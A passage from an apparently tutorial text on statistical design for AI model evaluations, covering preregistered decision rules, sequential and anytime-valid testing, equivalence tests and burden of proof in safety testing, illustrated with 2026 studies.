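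One test looked for hindsight bias in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model estimated how likely an outcome was. In a separate call, it learned that the outcome had occurred and had to make the estimate as if it didn't know. Jhang predicted higher estimates in the second case. In simulations based on a small development set, the test detected a 5-point bias in the predicted direction every time when the analysis used only complete items, but 0.3% of the time when it filled in missing answers with the least favourable possible values. The frozen rule screened tests by the complete-item figure, so this test stayed on the list.

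Estimates were instead 3.2 points lower after the model learned the outcome, and the test failed. No Sonnet answers were missing, so the 0.3% did not affect the result, though an author looking for an excuse could have cited it. Switching to a one-sided test in the observed direction was a stronger temptation, because it would have made this result and five others in the study significant. Jhang reported these six reversals as descriptive and wrote that they were "not six new tests". Counting them as findings would have been the one-sided switch in the table above.

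In another test, the study lost a finding because of the rule. Asking Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low setting for five estimates changed the hindsight measure by 1.6 points, and the p-value of 0.011 was below that test's corrected threshold of 0.017. But one answer was missing from one of the 90 items. The plan required the result to survive the least favourable value for that answer, and with that value the p-value rose to 0.17. Jhang left the test out of the confirmed results, which numbered 11 instead of 12. The study departed from its plan in some respects. Software updates forced changes to one model's setup, and Jhang kept 359 answers from a session that an error had interrupted, which the paper discloses as a deviation.

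*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) evaluates memory in models that control robots. Before one experiment, the researchers froze a power simulation that assumed paired runs would disagree 5% of the time under a sham change, which should have no effect. The actual rate was between 12% and 14.5%. They recalculated what their design could detect and published the new figures, but described them as a diagnostic that does not replace the frozen analysis.

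In another comparison in the same paper, the registered rule allowed the researchers to declare an effect only if the pairs favouring one condition outnumbered those favouring the other by at least 8, and the difference was 7. The design had 80% power only for effects of roughly 14 to 22 percentage points, so they could easily have argued that one pair should not decide the result, but they recorded the verdict as unresolved. They also checked whether excluding a task under another registered rule had affected the outcome. The robot had succeeded on that task in all 24 runs under both conditions, so restoring it would have added no pairs favouring either condition and left the difference at 7.

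## When can the plan be changed without spoiling the test?

The evaluators had to keep their threshold after seeing B's 1.5-point lead, but other parts of a plan can sometimes change. A plan may need to change because the models disagree more often than expected, a provider drops a setting, or more funding allows extra questions. A change does not affect the error rate if it could not have depended on the effect in the data. If it does depend on the effect, the error rate still holds as long as the frozen rule specified that dependence and compensated for it, usually with a stricter threshold. Adding 1,050 questions because B had narrowly missed the threshold met neither condition, so it raised the share of false winners from 5% to 8.3%.

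### Checking the noise without seeing the gap

The plan for A and B assumed a discordance rate of 12%. Suppose that after 525 questions a script counts the questions that exactly one model got right, and prints only that number. The evaluators expected 63, but the script prints 105, a rate of 20%. At that rate, 80% power to detect a 3-point gap takes about 1,740 questions, so they extend the run to that length.

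This does not affect the Type I error rate. If A and B are equally good, each is equally likely to get a discordant question right. The script shows only the number of discordant questions, not which model got them right, so the odds stay equal whatever sample size the evaluators choose from that number. The only drawback is the 690 extra questions.

The disagreement count limits how large the gap can be, since models that disagree on 2% of questions can't be more than 2 points apart, but it doesn't show which model is ahead. Total scores are riskier to look at, because someone who knows A's accuracy and the average accuracy of the two models can work out B's. Drug trials use a check similar to the disagreement count, in which statisticians re-estimate the variance from pooled data without knowing which patients received the drug. Regulators generally accept a larger trial on that basis if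 the protocol provided for it.

Xiao ran a strict version in August 2026, training a small language model to complete computer-aided design (CAD) programs for mechanical parts. Each program had a short header naming features of the part, such as "circle" or "thin". Xiao tested whether a model given a wrong header writes worse completions than a model trained without headers. The test used 400 programs, three training seeds (repeated trainings from different random starts) and two header formats.

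Many programs got the same score from both models. These ties don't show which model is better, so the number of non-zero differences limits what the test can detect. Xiao froze the protocol at 02:25 UTC on 6 August, twelve minutes before the evaluation began, and set a minimum of 60 non-zero differences per seed. If at least two seeds fell short in either format, Xiao would report the run as underpowered and inconclusive. Any larger study would be a separate experiment with 800 programs and its own registration, and Xiao would never pool its results with those of the first. If the counts were high enough, the sample would stay at 400 whatever the results.

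A separate script did the counting. Xiao inspected its parsed code to confirm that it could not calculate a mean, a direction or a p-value, so the blinding did not rely on anyone's self-restraint. The counts were 123, 113 and 126 for one format and 123, 116 and 126 for the other, so the sample stayed at 400. Xiao ran the main test only after this check. The model without headers scored 0.406 on a measure of how many intended features the finished part had, compared with 0.325 and 0.254 for the two formats with wrong headers.

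The script counted programs, but the 400 programs gave the model only 298 distinct prompts, and 41 of the programs shared a single prompt. When Xiao averaged the duplicates, the p-value of one of the six results rose from 0.011 to 0.098, so it was no longer significant, although the frozen criterion still held. The script could have counted distinct prompts instead without revealing anything about the effect.

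### Stopping at a precision or at a verdict

Evaluators can also collect data until the confidence interval is narrow enough. For A and B, the interval's width depends almost entirely on the discordance rate and the number of questions, so stopping when the 95% interval is 4.2 points wide amounts to a blinded check after every question.

Kazin (2026), in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, compared this kind of rule with one that stops at a verdict, using simulated tosses of a fair coin. The coin is called biased if the 95% Bayesian interval for its rate of heads lies wholly outside the range from 45% to 55%, and practically fair if the interval lies wholly inside. Stopping as soon as either happened falsely labeled about 6% of fair coins as biased. Stopping only when the interval was 8 percentage points wide produced no false verdicts but left 62% of runs undecided. Kazin proposes continuing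 until the interval is narrow enough and the verdict is clear, which produced no false verdicts, left 2% of runs undecided and took a median of 5% more tosses.

Those zeros depend on the wide margin as well as the stopping rule. An interval 8 points wide takes about 600 tosses, and it lies outside the range only if at least about 59% of them come up the same way. A fair coin does that about once in 100,000 runs. But a coin that comes up heads exactly 55% of the time would be classified as biased about half the time with an unlimited budget, because Kazin's rule continues until there is a verdict.

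### Planned looks at the result

Evaluators may still want to stop early when one model is clearly ahead. In a group-sequential test, they fix the number of looks at the data in advance and set a threshold for each, so that the total chance of declaring a winner between equal models is 5%. With two equally spaced looks, a threshold of 2.18 standard errors at each look achieves this. If the models are equal, about 2.9% of evaluations cross the threshold at the first look and another 2.1% cross it only at the second.

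The thresholds don't have to be equal. The evaluators can demand 2.80 at the halfway point and leave the final threshold at 1.98, almost the ordinary value. All three plans below have 80% power to detect a 3-point gap at a discordance rate of 12%:

| Plan | Threshold halfway | Threshold at the end | Most questions | Average questions if B is 3 points better | Average questions if the models are equal |
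|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis | None | 1.96 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Equal thresholds | 2.18 | 2.18 | 1,165 | 895 | 1,150 |
| Strict first look | 2.80 | 1.98 | 1,060 | 950 | 1,055 |

Equal thresholds save the most questions when B is better, but require about 100 extra when it isn't. The strict first look adds almost no questions, so it is an easy choice for evaluators who doubt they will stop early.

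These thresholds assume that the first look comes exactly halfway. Alpha spending removes that restriction. The evaluators write down a function that sets how much of the 5% they may have used after any given share of the questions. The simplest function is proportional, so a look after 30% of the questions may use 1.5%, which requires 2.43 standard errors, and the final analysis gets the remaining 3.5%, which requires about 2.07. The time of a look may depend on the calendar or the budget, but not on how far B is ahead.

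Early wins exaggerate the gap, as wins from small samples do. With equal thresholds, for example, B can win at the halfway point only if it leads by at least 3.1 points. A report of an early stop should therefore include the stopping rule beside the estimate.

### Adding questions after seeing the gap

In the earlier example of a pause after 525 questions, with B 1.5 points ahead, the full run had about a 58% chance of ending in a significant result if the true gap was 3 points. Statisticians call this chance conditional power because they calculate it from the data so far and an assumed gap for the remaining questions. Evaluators can use it to enlarge the second half, a procedure called sample-size re-estimation. Raising conditional power to 80% for a 3-point gap would take a second half of about 920 questions instead of 525.

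An ordinary test on all 1,445 questions would no longer have a guaranteed error rate, because the size of the second half depended on B's lead in the first. The usual repair is to calculate z separately for each half and combine the two with the weights from the original plan:

z = √0.5 × z₁ + √0.5 × z₂.

If the models are equal, z₂ follows a standard normal distribution no matter how many questions the evaluators add. The combined z does too, so the threshold can stay at 1.96.

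The drawback is that the 920 new questions count only as much as the 525 planned ones. Suppose B leads by 2.0 points over the new questions. The combined p-value is 0.052, so B fails the test, although an ordinary test on all the answers would have given 0.046. Evaluators who choose this method have to accept such results.

For the remaining questions, the evaluators should keep assuming a gap of 3 points. Using the observed 1.5 points would require about 3,670 more questions, a figure as unreliable as a sample size based on a pilot's effect. Anyone who knows the formula can also work out B's lead from the new sample size, so the evaluators should hide that size from people still adjusting either model or its prompts.

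Conditional power can also show when to give up. If the evaluators care only whether B is better, they could plan to stop if B is not ahead after 525 questions. A B that isn't ahead by then would have at most about a one-in-five chance of winning, even if its true lead were 3 points. If the models are equal, this rule would end half of all evaluations early and cut the average length to about 790 questions. Power for a 3-point gap would fall by less than half a percentage point. The rule doesn't require a stricter threshold for declaring a win, because stopping this way can't create a false win.

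### Looking after every question

An anytime-valid test lets the evaluators check the results after every question and stop whenever they like. It relies on a running e-value, the kind of number the previous section used for choosing alpha after the data. In the comparison of A and B, the e-value starts at 1. Each question that only B gets right multiplies it by 1.25, each question that only A gets right multiplies it by 0.75, and the rest leave it unchanged. These factors come from the planning assumptions. With a 3-point gap and 12% discordance, B would win 62.5% of the discordant questions instead of 50%, so the factor for a B win is 62.5 ÷ 50 = 1.25.

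If the models are equal, the two factors are equally likely and average 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The chance that it reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, however long the evaluators continue. Declaring B better when the score reaches 40 therefore keeps B's chance of a false win at or below 2.5%, as under the original rule.

To have this freedom and keep 80% power for a 3-point gap, the evaluators must be ready to ask about 1,400 questions instead of 1,050. They would stop after about 840 on average if the gap is 3 points, but would nearly always use all 1,400 if the models are equal. If they kept the limit at 1,050, power would be about 67%.

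B's lead of 1.5 points means it won about 71 discordant questions and lost about 55, for a score of 1.02. Under this test the evaluators could not have declared B better, but they could have kept asking questions with no penalty, as long as they had frozen the test at the start.

The score also depends on the gap the evaluators planned for. It tends to grow only if the true gap is above about 1.5 points, so with a smaller real improvement it might never reach 40. Evaluators can guard against this by averaging several scores, each built for a different gap, but the average usually grows more slowly than the score that fits best.

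### Amendments made before the data exist

Researchers can change any part of the plan, including the threshold, if the data the change applies to do not yet exist. If they record the date of each change and what its author had already seen, readers can check this.

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* has a chain of three amendments in a public repository. One of its experiments tested whether language-model agents' earnings matched what they knew, by letting agents with different information bet against each other.

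| Amendment | Reason | What the author had seen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's provider rejected a setting that controls randomness | No results | Dropped the setting |
| 2 | Two contradictions in the plan | A small preliminary test | Changed how to measure joint information and replaced the betting markets |
| 3 | Faults in the first run of the betting experiment | Data from that run | Corrected the prompts, output format and analysis program, and repeated the faulty parts |

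Amendment 2 fixed a criterion that no result could have met. In one test, one agent saw a random coin toss and another saw a signal that combined the coin with a hidden bit. Neither clue alone gives any information about the bit, but together they reveal it. The plan required a gain of at least 0.347 from combining the clues, but its formula multiplied the two agents' separate probabilities. Two 50–50 estimates combine this way into another 50–50 estimate, so the gain would always have been zero. The author noticed this while writing the software, before the main runs, and decided to show both clues to one agent instead. The measured gain was 0.621.

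Amendment 3 deserves more caution because the author made it after collecting data. In the first run, the software could read only 36% of the agents' bets, and one prompt told an agent that it could not see a clue and then showed the clue. Neither fault depends on whether the predictions were right. The author also kept the parts that had worked and did not repeat them to get better numbers. Still, the narrowest pass in the experiment, a deviation of 0.0457 against a limit of 0.05, came from a part the author had repeated.

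The author found one more defect after the main runs. A threshold in another comparison depended on the noise in conditions that never occurred, so nobody could calculate it. It was too late to amend the rule, so the author reported the comparison as inconclusive instead of inventing a new threshold.

Some amendments make it harder to show an effect, even when they are registered before the data are collected. Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, studied language models that keep obeying an instruction after the user has withdrawn it. Zhu planned to test whether a one-sentence note about the withdrawal reduces such failures. Zhu later added a control group that received an irrelevant note of similar length, and registered the change before collecting that group's data. With two main comparisons, each had to meet a stricter standard. The withdrawal note reduced failures by 4.8 percentage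 points, and the adjusted interval still excluded zero. But a second analysis, a sign test on the tasks, gave a p-value of 0.041 before the adjustment and 0.083 after it, which Zhu reported as borderline.

In another part of the study, Zhu raised the number of repetitions from one to three after nine episodes, so that the upper limit on an observed failure rate of zero would be at least as low as in an abandoned earlier version. Nine episodes out of about 600 could hardly have influenced the result, and readers can judge this because Zhu disclosed the number.

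The protocol for *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* went through 44 amendments, many in response to results from development data for 2022 to 2024. But the final test used prices from August to October 2026, which the researchers opened once. They added one hypothesis after seeing a favourable development result, and its test on the new prices was inconclusive. They also chose which types of market notice to include after counting the types in the test period. That count used the test inputs but not the prices, and the protocol included an analysis without the restriction.

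### A criterion that no result could meet

In the betting experiment, the impossible criterion was found before the test. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) reports one that was found afterward. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source code, but with meaningless names such as "param_1". Language models can replace these with sensible names. To test whether the models work out the names from the code or recall them from training, the study scrambled the names in the input and measured how much worse the recovered names became.

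The registered rule required a p-value below 0.05 on five functions from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares pairs by the sign and rank of their differences. If scrambling has no effect, each of the five differences is equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. The two most extreme patterns are all positive and all negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 32, or 0.0625. The test could not reach significance, so its Type I error rate was zero and its power was zero for an effect of any size. With six functions, the smallest possible p-value would have been 2 ÷ 64, or about 0.031, which is below the threshold.

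The usual formula for the minimum detectable effect doesn't reveal this problem. Asjad's table gives detectable effects of 0.101 and 0.046 for five functions in the study's two collections, although simulating the registered test would have shown a power of zero. Evaluators can find such defects before they freeze the rule by running the whole analysis on invented data with an enormous effect, because a rule that fails there can't pass on any data.

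Asjad called the criterion a defect in the registration, not a property of the data, and listed the hypothesis as undecided. Asjad then registered extensions, first to 12 functions in each collection and then to all 25 textbook functions in one and all 20 functions in the other, and promised to report a changed conclusion as prominently as a confirmed one. In the textbook collection, removing type information from the names appeared to matter at 12 functions, with an effect of 0.054 (p = 0.021), but with all 25 the effect was −0.005 (p = 0.65). In the other collection, a similar effect fell from 0.031 (p = 0.034) to 0.019 (p = 0.123). If Asjad had stopped at 12, the paper would have reported two nominally significant effects that lost significance with more data.

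The extended samples still included the original five functions, so the later tests did not use entirely new data. The original criterion could not be met, so it used up none of the 5% allowed for false positives, but the tests at 12 functions and at the full size were two looks at the data without a corrected threshold. This matters less here because no comparison was significant at the full size. It would have mattered more if Asjad had wanted to claim a confirmed effect, and it is a good reason to leave the hypothesis undecided.

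A defect like this invalidates a verdict but doesn't support the opposite one. Asjad's test could not have succeeded, so its failure was not evidence for or against an effect. B's miss is different, because the rule for A and B could have produced a win. For another main hypothesis, Asjad's two registered tests missed, with p-values of 0.079 and 0.081, while a bootstrap confidence interval excluded zero. Asjad kept the verdict of the registered tests because they had no defect.

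A trial run can also catch defects other than impossible thresholds. Asjad had also registered a program for checking whether two pieces of code are equivalent, without first trying it on decompiled code. It gave informative comparisons for 9% of the pairs, against a registered minimum of 20%, so three of the six hypotheses became untestable. Changing one setting raised the figure to 19.3%, one pair short of the minimum, and Asjad left the verdict unchanged. According to Asjad, testing a single function before registration would have exposed the problem in an afternoon.

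### Testing again with a new rule

Researchers who discover a flaw in their decision rule after seeing the results should disclose it and keep the original result in the report. They can then register a better rule and apply it to new data. The new rule can use anything they learned from the old run, such as the discordance rate, a fault in the grading software or a more suitable alpha, but the old answers can't count towards the new verdict.

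If the evaluators of A and B decided that a 1.5-point gap would matter after all, they would need about 4,200 new questions for 80% power, and B's lead on the first 1,050 would not count. As with the safety test, a second evaluation gives B a second chance to win, which raises the risk of a false win from 2.5% to 4.9%. Evaluators can keep the total risk at 2.5% by allowing 1.25% for each evaluation, but only if they planned for two at the start. Otherwise, they should report both results.

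Xiao's 400-program study was a follow-up of this kind. An earlier evaluation on 38 distinct programs had pointed in the same direction, but for one header format the result was significant for only one of three seeds. Xiao froze a new protocol and drew a new sample, which shared only two programs with the old one, instead of arguing that the earlier study had lacked power. Xiao reported the two studies separately, without pooling them.

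Sometimes only part of the data is new. Xiao later wanted to compare the main model with a control model, trained on mismatched headers, using the same 400 programs. Xiao had seen the main model's scores but froze the comparison before the control's scores existed. Xiao copied the decision rules and thresholds from an earlier protocol and disclosed which half of the data was already known. Copying the rules matters because a researcher who knows one model's scores could otherwise choose a threshold that those scores make easier to reach.

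Asjad wrote the 20 functions in the second collection after committing the plan, so that no existing model could have memorised them. The functions are now public, so models trained later may have seen them. Testing the undecided hypothesis again on later models would need new functions, and Asjad recommends having someone who does not know the hypothesis write them.

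## How should a result that misses the threshold be read?

B finished 1.5 points ahead of A with a p-value of 0.16, so under the frozen rule the test has not shown a difference. The buyers still have to choose a model. The gap may be too small to matter, or the evaluation may have been too imprecise to settle the question, and the p-value doesn't show which is true.

### Sorting results with a confidence interval

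To tell a negligible difference from an unresolved result, the evaluators need a margin, the largest gap they would treat as negligible. Suppose the margin is 2 points in either direction, a little below the 3 points that buyers would pay for. If the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, the evaluators have detected a difference. If the 90% interval lies entirely between −2 and 2, they have shown that any difference is negligible. If neither holds, the result is unresolved.

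| Questions | B's lead (points) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 3.0 | 0.9 to 5.1 | 1.2 to 4.8 | Difference detected |
| 1,050 | 1.5 | −0.6 to 3.6 | −0.3 to 3.3 | Unresolved |
| 10,500 | 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.9 | −0.4 to 0.8 | Difference negligible |
| 10,500 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Difference detected, and negligible |

The conclusions in the last row are compatible because, with enough questions, evaluators can be confident both that B is better and that the improvement is too small to be worth paying for.

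Two nonsignificant results from the same paper can need different readings. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) compared how often career plans about men and about women described the person as driven and independent. In 800 plans written by a language model with a neutral prompt, the gap was 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.105). The 95% interval, worked out from the test statistic, runs from about −0.004 to 0.042, so any gap is small. In 41 plans that students wrote with the same model's help, the gap was 0.032 (p = 0.49), but the interval ran from −0.054 to 0.122. That interval includes 0.117, the significant gap among students who worked without AI. Hossain and colleagues took the result for assisted students as a sign that neutral assistance does not introduce stereotyping, but 41 plans can't show that the gap is negligible. Their main finding, a gap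 of 0.242 among students whose model had a biased prompt, doesn't depend on this interpretation.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. For A and B, the null hypothesis becomes that the true gap is at least 2 points in either direction, and the evaluators must reject both possibilities.

The evaluators first test whether B could be 2 or more points better. B's observed lead of 1.5 points is 0.5 points, or 0.47 standard errors, below 2, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.32. They then test whether A could be 2 or more points better. The observed result is 3.5 points, or 3.27 standard errors, away from that, which gives a p-value of 0.0005. The evaluators can declare the models equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05, and the first is not. They have not shown a difference either, so the result is inconclusive.

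The 90% interval gives the same answer in one step. Each one-sided test has a 5% error rate, so the matching interval leaves out 5% at each end. The error rates don't add up to 10%, because the true gap can't be 2 points in B's favour and 2 points in A's favour at once. Hoenig and Heisey note that the procedure is slightly conservative. With 1,050 questions and a true gap of exactly 2 points, the evaluators would wrongly declare equivalence about 3% of the time, rather than 5%.

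The evaluators could have declared equivalence with a margin of 3.5 points but not with 3, because the interval reaches 3.3. Any result would count as equivalent with a wide enough margin, so the margin has to be part of the frozen rule. The rule for A and B had none, so the evaluators can't announce equivalence now, but they can publish the interval and let readers apply their own margins.

The evaluation was unlikely to show equivalence. That required the whole 90% interval to fall between −2 and 2 points. The interval is about 3.5 points wide, so the observed lead would have had to be below 0.24 points. Two equally good models would produce a lead that small only 18% of the time.

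### Why "not significant, but power was high" is a poor substitute

Researchers who have no equivalence test often call a difference negligible if the result is not significant and the test had high power at the margin. Besides the power approach paradox, this rule has another fault noted earlier, which is that it becomes harder to satisfy as the measurement improves. The table compares it with the equivalence test at a margin of 2 points and a discordance rate of 12%, and gives the largest lead at which each rule would call the gap negligible:

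| Questions | Not significant, with at least 80% power | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | Never (power is 46%) | 0.2 points |
| 2,360 | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 5,000 | 1.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 10,500 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 1.8 points |

The equivalence test becomes easier to pass as the measurement improves. The power rule is also too lenient when there are fewer questions. With 2,360 questions, it would accept a lead of 1.4 points, even though the 90% interval extends to about 2.6 points.

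### How many questions an equivalence claim needs

The sample size for an equivalence test comes from the same kind of formula as before, with the margin in place of the target gap. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (August 2026) gives it for a true gap of zero:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × discordance rate ÷ margin².

Compression stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. Developers often describe a compressed model as practically identical to the original because its benchmark score fell by a fraction of a point. The paper's author collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals from public records that include the answer to every question. The median discordance rate was 12%, the same as for A and B. At a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.12 ÷ 0.02², or about 1,855 questions.

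These figures are too low for 80% power. The 0.84 gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of passing, but equivalence requires both to pass. If the models are equally good, each test fails 20% of the time, on opposite sides, so both pass only 60% of the time. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 restores 80% power and raises the requirement to about 2,570. The last column of the table makes this correction:

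| Benchmark | Median discordance rate | Questions, as published | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,960 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

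The correction also reverses the paper's claim that detecting a gap as large as the margin takes more questions than certifying equivalence. Detection takes fewer, about 2,350 for a 2-point gap at a discordance rate of 12%.

Both columns assume that the models are exactly equal. If compression really lowers the score by 1 point, the true loss is only 1 point below the 2-point margin, and the required sample size rises to about 7,420. It grows without limit as the true loss approaches the margin.

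MMLU needs almost three times as many questions as GPQA, even though GPQA is harder by most accounts and the original models' median accuracy was lower on it (37%, compared with 49% on MMLU). Only questions on which the models disagree add noise, and the models disagreed on 14% of MMLU questions but on fewer than 5% of GPQA questions. If two models fail on the same hard questions, the comparison is precise however low their scores are. Evaluators therefore can't guess the sample size from a benchmark's difficulty, and have to measure how often their own pair of models disagrees.

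Disagreement can also be high when the scores match. In one comparison on 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers into wrong ones and 34 wrong answers into right ones. The observed gap was zero and the p-value was 1, but the 90% interval extends about 6.9 points on either side of zero, so the result doesn't establish that the two versions perform equally well.

At a 2-point margin, 1,207 of the 1,707 comparisons (71%) were unresolved, meaning the author could neither certify equivalence nor detect a difference. Of the rest, 121 were certified as equivalent and 390 had a detectable difference, with 11 in both groups. Better compression did not reduce the unresolved share. For one vendor, it was 78% among newer models and 69% among older ones, partly because fewer of the newer models' comparisons had a detectable loss.

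### Who should bear the burden of proof

The choice of null hypothesis determines who benefits from a weak test. Hoenig and Heisey doubt that many researchers realise they can choose it.

Suppose a developer releases a new model unless it gives significantly more harmful answers than the old one, at a one-sided alpha of 0.05. The old model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the new one 2%. If each model answers its own set of 300 prompts, the new model passes about 85% of the time. With 100 prompts each, it passes about 98% of the time. The smaller test makes the new model look safer, even though its rate of harmful answers hasn't changed.

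If the null hypothesis is instead that the model is unsafe, a small test makes it harder for the developer to show that a safe model is safe. The test that required no harmful answers in 300 prompts works this way, because a pass rejects the hypothesis that the harm rate is 1% or more. The developer can improve a safe model's chances of passing only by running a larger or more discriminating test. This is one reason the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims that a model is safe, or that a new version is no more dangerous than the last. The developer also usually controls the testing budget, while other people bear much of the harm if the claim is wrong.

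The burden of proving safety has to come with a margin, since no test can show that a harm rate is zero. It can also be impractical to meet. Kaur calculates that a clean run of 458 prompts, with no harmful responses, multiplies the odds that a model's harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by ten. For the rarest harms, no feasible number of clean prompts is enough, and a developer who has to prove safety must find other evidence.

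One possibility is to run a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones. In an illustration by Kaur, a red-teaming campaign elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is safe, which is as much evidence for safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would provide at a harm rate of 0.1%. These rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones before relying on such a campaign. If a campaign elicited harm from safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure would provide no evidence, however high its success rate.

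### A rule with three outcomes

A rule that recognises only "pass" and "fail" doesn't cover an unresolved result, so people argue about it after they have seen it. Evaluators can avoid this by defining three outcomes, "pass", "fail" and "unresolved", and choosing an action for each before the test.

The buyers would switch from A to B if B were significantly better. If the gap were negligible, they would keep the cheaper A and stop testing. If the result were unresolved, they would also keep A, but a new evaluation would still be worthwhile.

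In the safety test, one harmful answer in 300 prompts is unresolved. The 90% interval for the harm rate runs from about 0.02% to 1.6%, so the data show neither that the rate is below 1% nor that it is above. Because the burden is on the developers, the model should not pass, but the rule can allow a second test. To keep the overall chance of passing a 1% model below 5%, the developers have to divide that risk between the two tests:

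| Harmful answers in 368 prompts | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass: the rate is below 1% | Release |
| 1 to 7 | Unresolved | Hold the release and send 555 new prompts; pass if at most one answer is harmful, otherwise withhold the model |
| 8 or more | Fail: the rate is above 1% | Withhold the model and correct the fault |

A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time passes at one of the two stages 4.8% of the time. A model that gives them 0.2% of the time passes 84% of the time, compared with 55% in the original test. Because the rule includes the extra prompts from the start, nobody has to argue for them after a failure by citing low power.

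A rule that allows an unresolved outcome also needs to limit retests, or developers could keep testing until the model passed. Here the second test is final, because the rule counts any result on it other than a pass as a failure.

### A trial of laboratory help from language models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work, raises all of these questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience took part. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was completing three tasks, done with non-hazardous materials, that together model part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Five people in the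 internet group (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%) completed all three.

The planners had expected far more successes. From pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, a difference of 21.6 percentage points. Detecting that difference with 90% power, using a one-sided test at an alpha of 0.05, required about 75 people per group. In a companion study, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. At those rates, the power would have been about 75%.

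The researchers had registered a z-test, which is unreliable when successes are this rare. They replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the p-value directly from the counts. The change was legitimate because they made it before learning who was in which group, so they could not see which group it would favour. The one-sided p-value was 0.76.

Hong and colleagues also calculated power afterwards, using the success rate in the internet group. They report about 36% power if the models doubled the odds of success and 73% if they tripled them. This is the legitimate kind of post-hoc power, because the two effect sizes did not come from the results. The figures look high, though. A direct calculation for Fisher's test gives about 25% and a little under 60%, so the published figures may be for a different test. Detecting a doubling of a 6.6% success rate with 80% power would have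 taken at least 250 people per group.

How the trial should be read depends on whether the two success rates are compared as a ratio or as a difference. The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes the 2.15 the planners had expected, so the trial did not rule out the relative benefit it was designed to find. In percentage points, the interval runs from about 10 points worse to 7 points better, which excludes the expected gain of 21.6. This is some reassurance to someone worried about how many beginners could succeed at these tasks in eight weeks, but the trial provides little evidence about whether models double a small risk.

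The researchers then fitted a Bayesian model to all five of the trial's tasks, including two outside the main sequence. They fitted four versions and chose one by cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts data it was not fitted to. Using that version, they estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

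The statistical model uses much more of the data than the main test, and the paper labels it as post hoc, but it addresses success on a typical single task rather than on all three. The model group's advantage was clearest in cell culture (68.8% success against 55.3%), and pooling tasks lets a gain on one raise the estimates for the others. Five tasks are also a small basis for predicting a new one. The interval contains both 1 and the planned ratio of 2.15, so this result is unresolved too. The abstract's "modest performance benefit" describes an estimated benefit that the trial did not establish.

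Cell culture narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.059 among all participants. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the p-value was 0.025, and according to the discussion section the models did improve performance on this task. The plan made the analysis of all participants primary, so the accurate summary is that the test missed the threshold and a supporting analysis favoured the models. The trial does not show that the effect is negligible either. Citing it as evidence that models give beginners no dangerous help would require an upper limit on the effect below a margin declared in advance, and the trial had no such margin. It also tested models from mid-2025, so its limits on the effect do not apply to later models.

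### Two explanations of a miss

Papers that report a miss often add a power calculation, and the wording around it shows what its authors think the calculation can do.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) compared a system that scores scientific manuscripts with a one-paragraph prompt to the same language model. The measure was the chance that an accepted paper scores higher than a rejected one. Over 100 papers, it was 0.87 for the full system and 0.80 for the prompt. The rule, fixed in advance, required the interval for the difference to exclude zero, but the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.16. Georgantas reported the miss and claimed "neither superiority nor equivalence". The interval alone is enough to justify that conclusion, though the paper also notes that the smallest detectable difference was about 0.10. However, the abstract says that the short prompt does almost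 as well as the full system, which the result does not establish, because the interval includes differences up to 0.16, which would be large.

*Memory Canonicalization* (Vadnere and Lonarkar, 2026) tested whether rewriting an AI system's stored notes more explicitly makes different models interpret them the same way. On 172 notes, agreement about facts rose from 0.730 to 0.739, with a p-value of 0.46. The paper lists as a limitation that the pilot was "underpowered for the effect sizes observed", and estimates that detecting an improvement that small would take 10 to 15 times as many notes.

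Like observed power, an estimate of how many notes would be needed only restates the p-value if it is calculated from the observed result. A p-value of 0.46 corresponds to a z of 0.73, and raising z to 2.80 would take about 15 times as many notes, since (2.80 ÷ 0.73)² ≈ 15.

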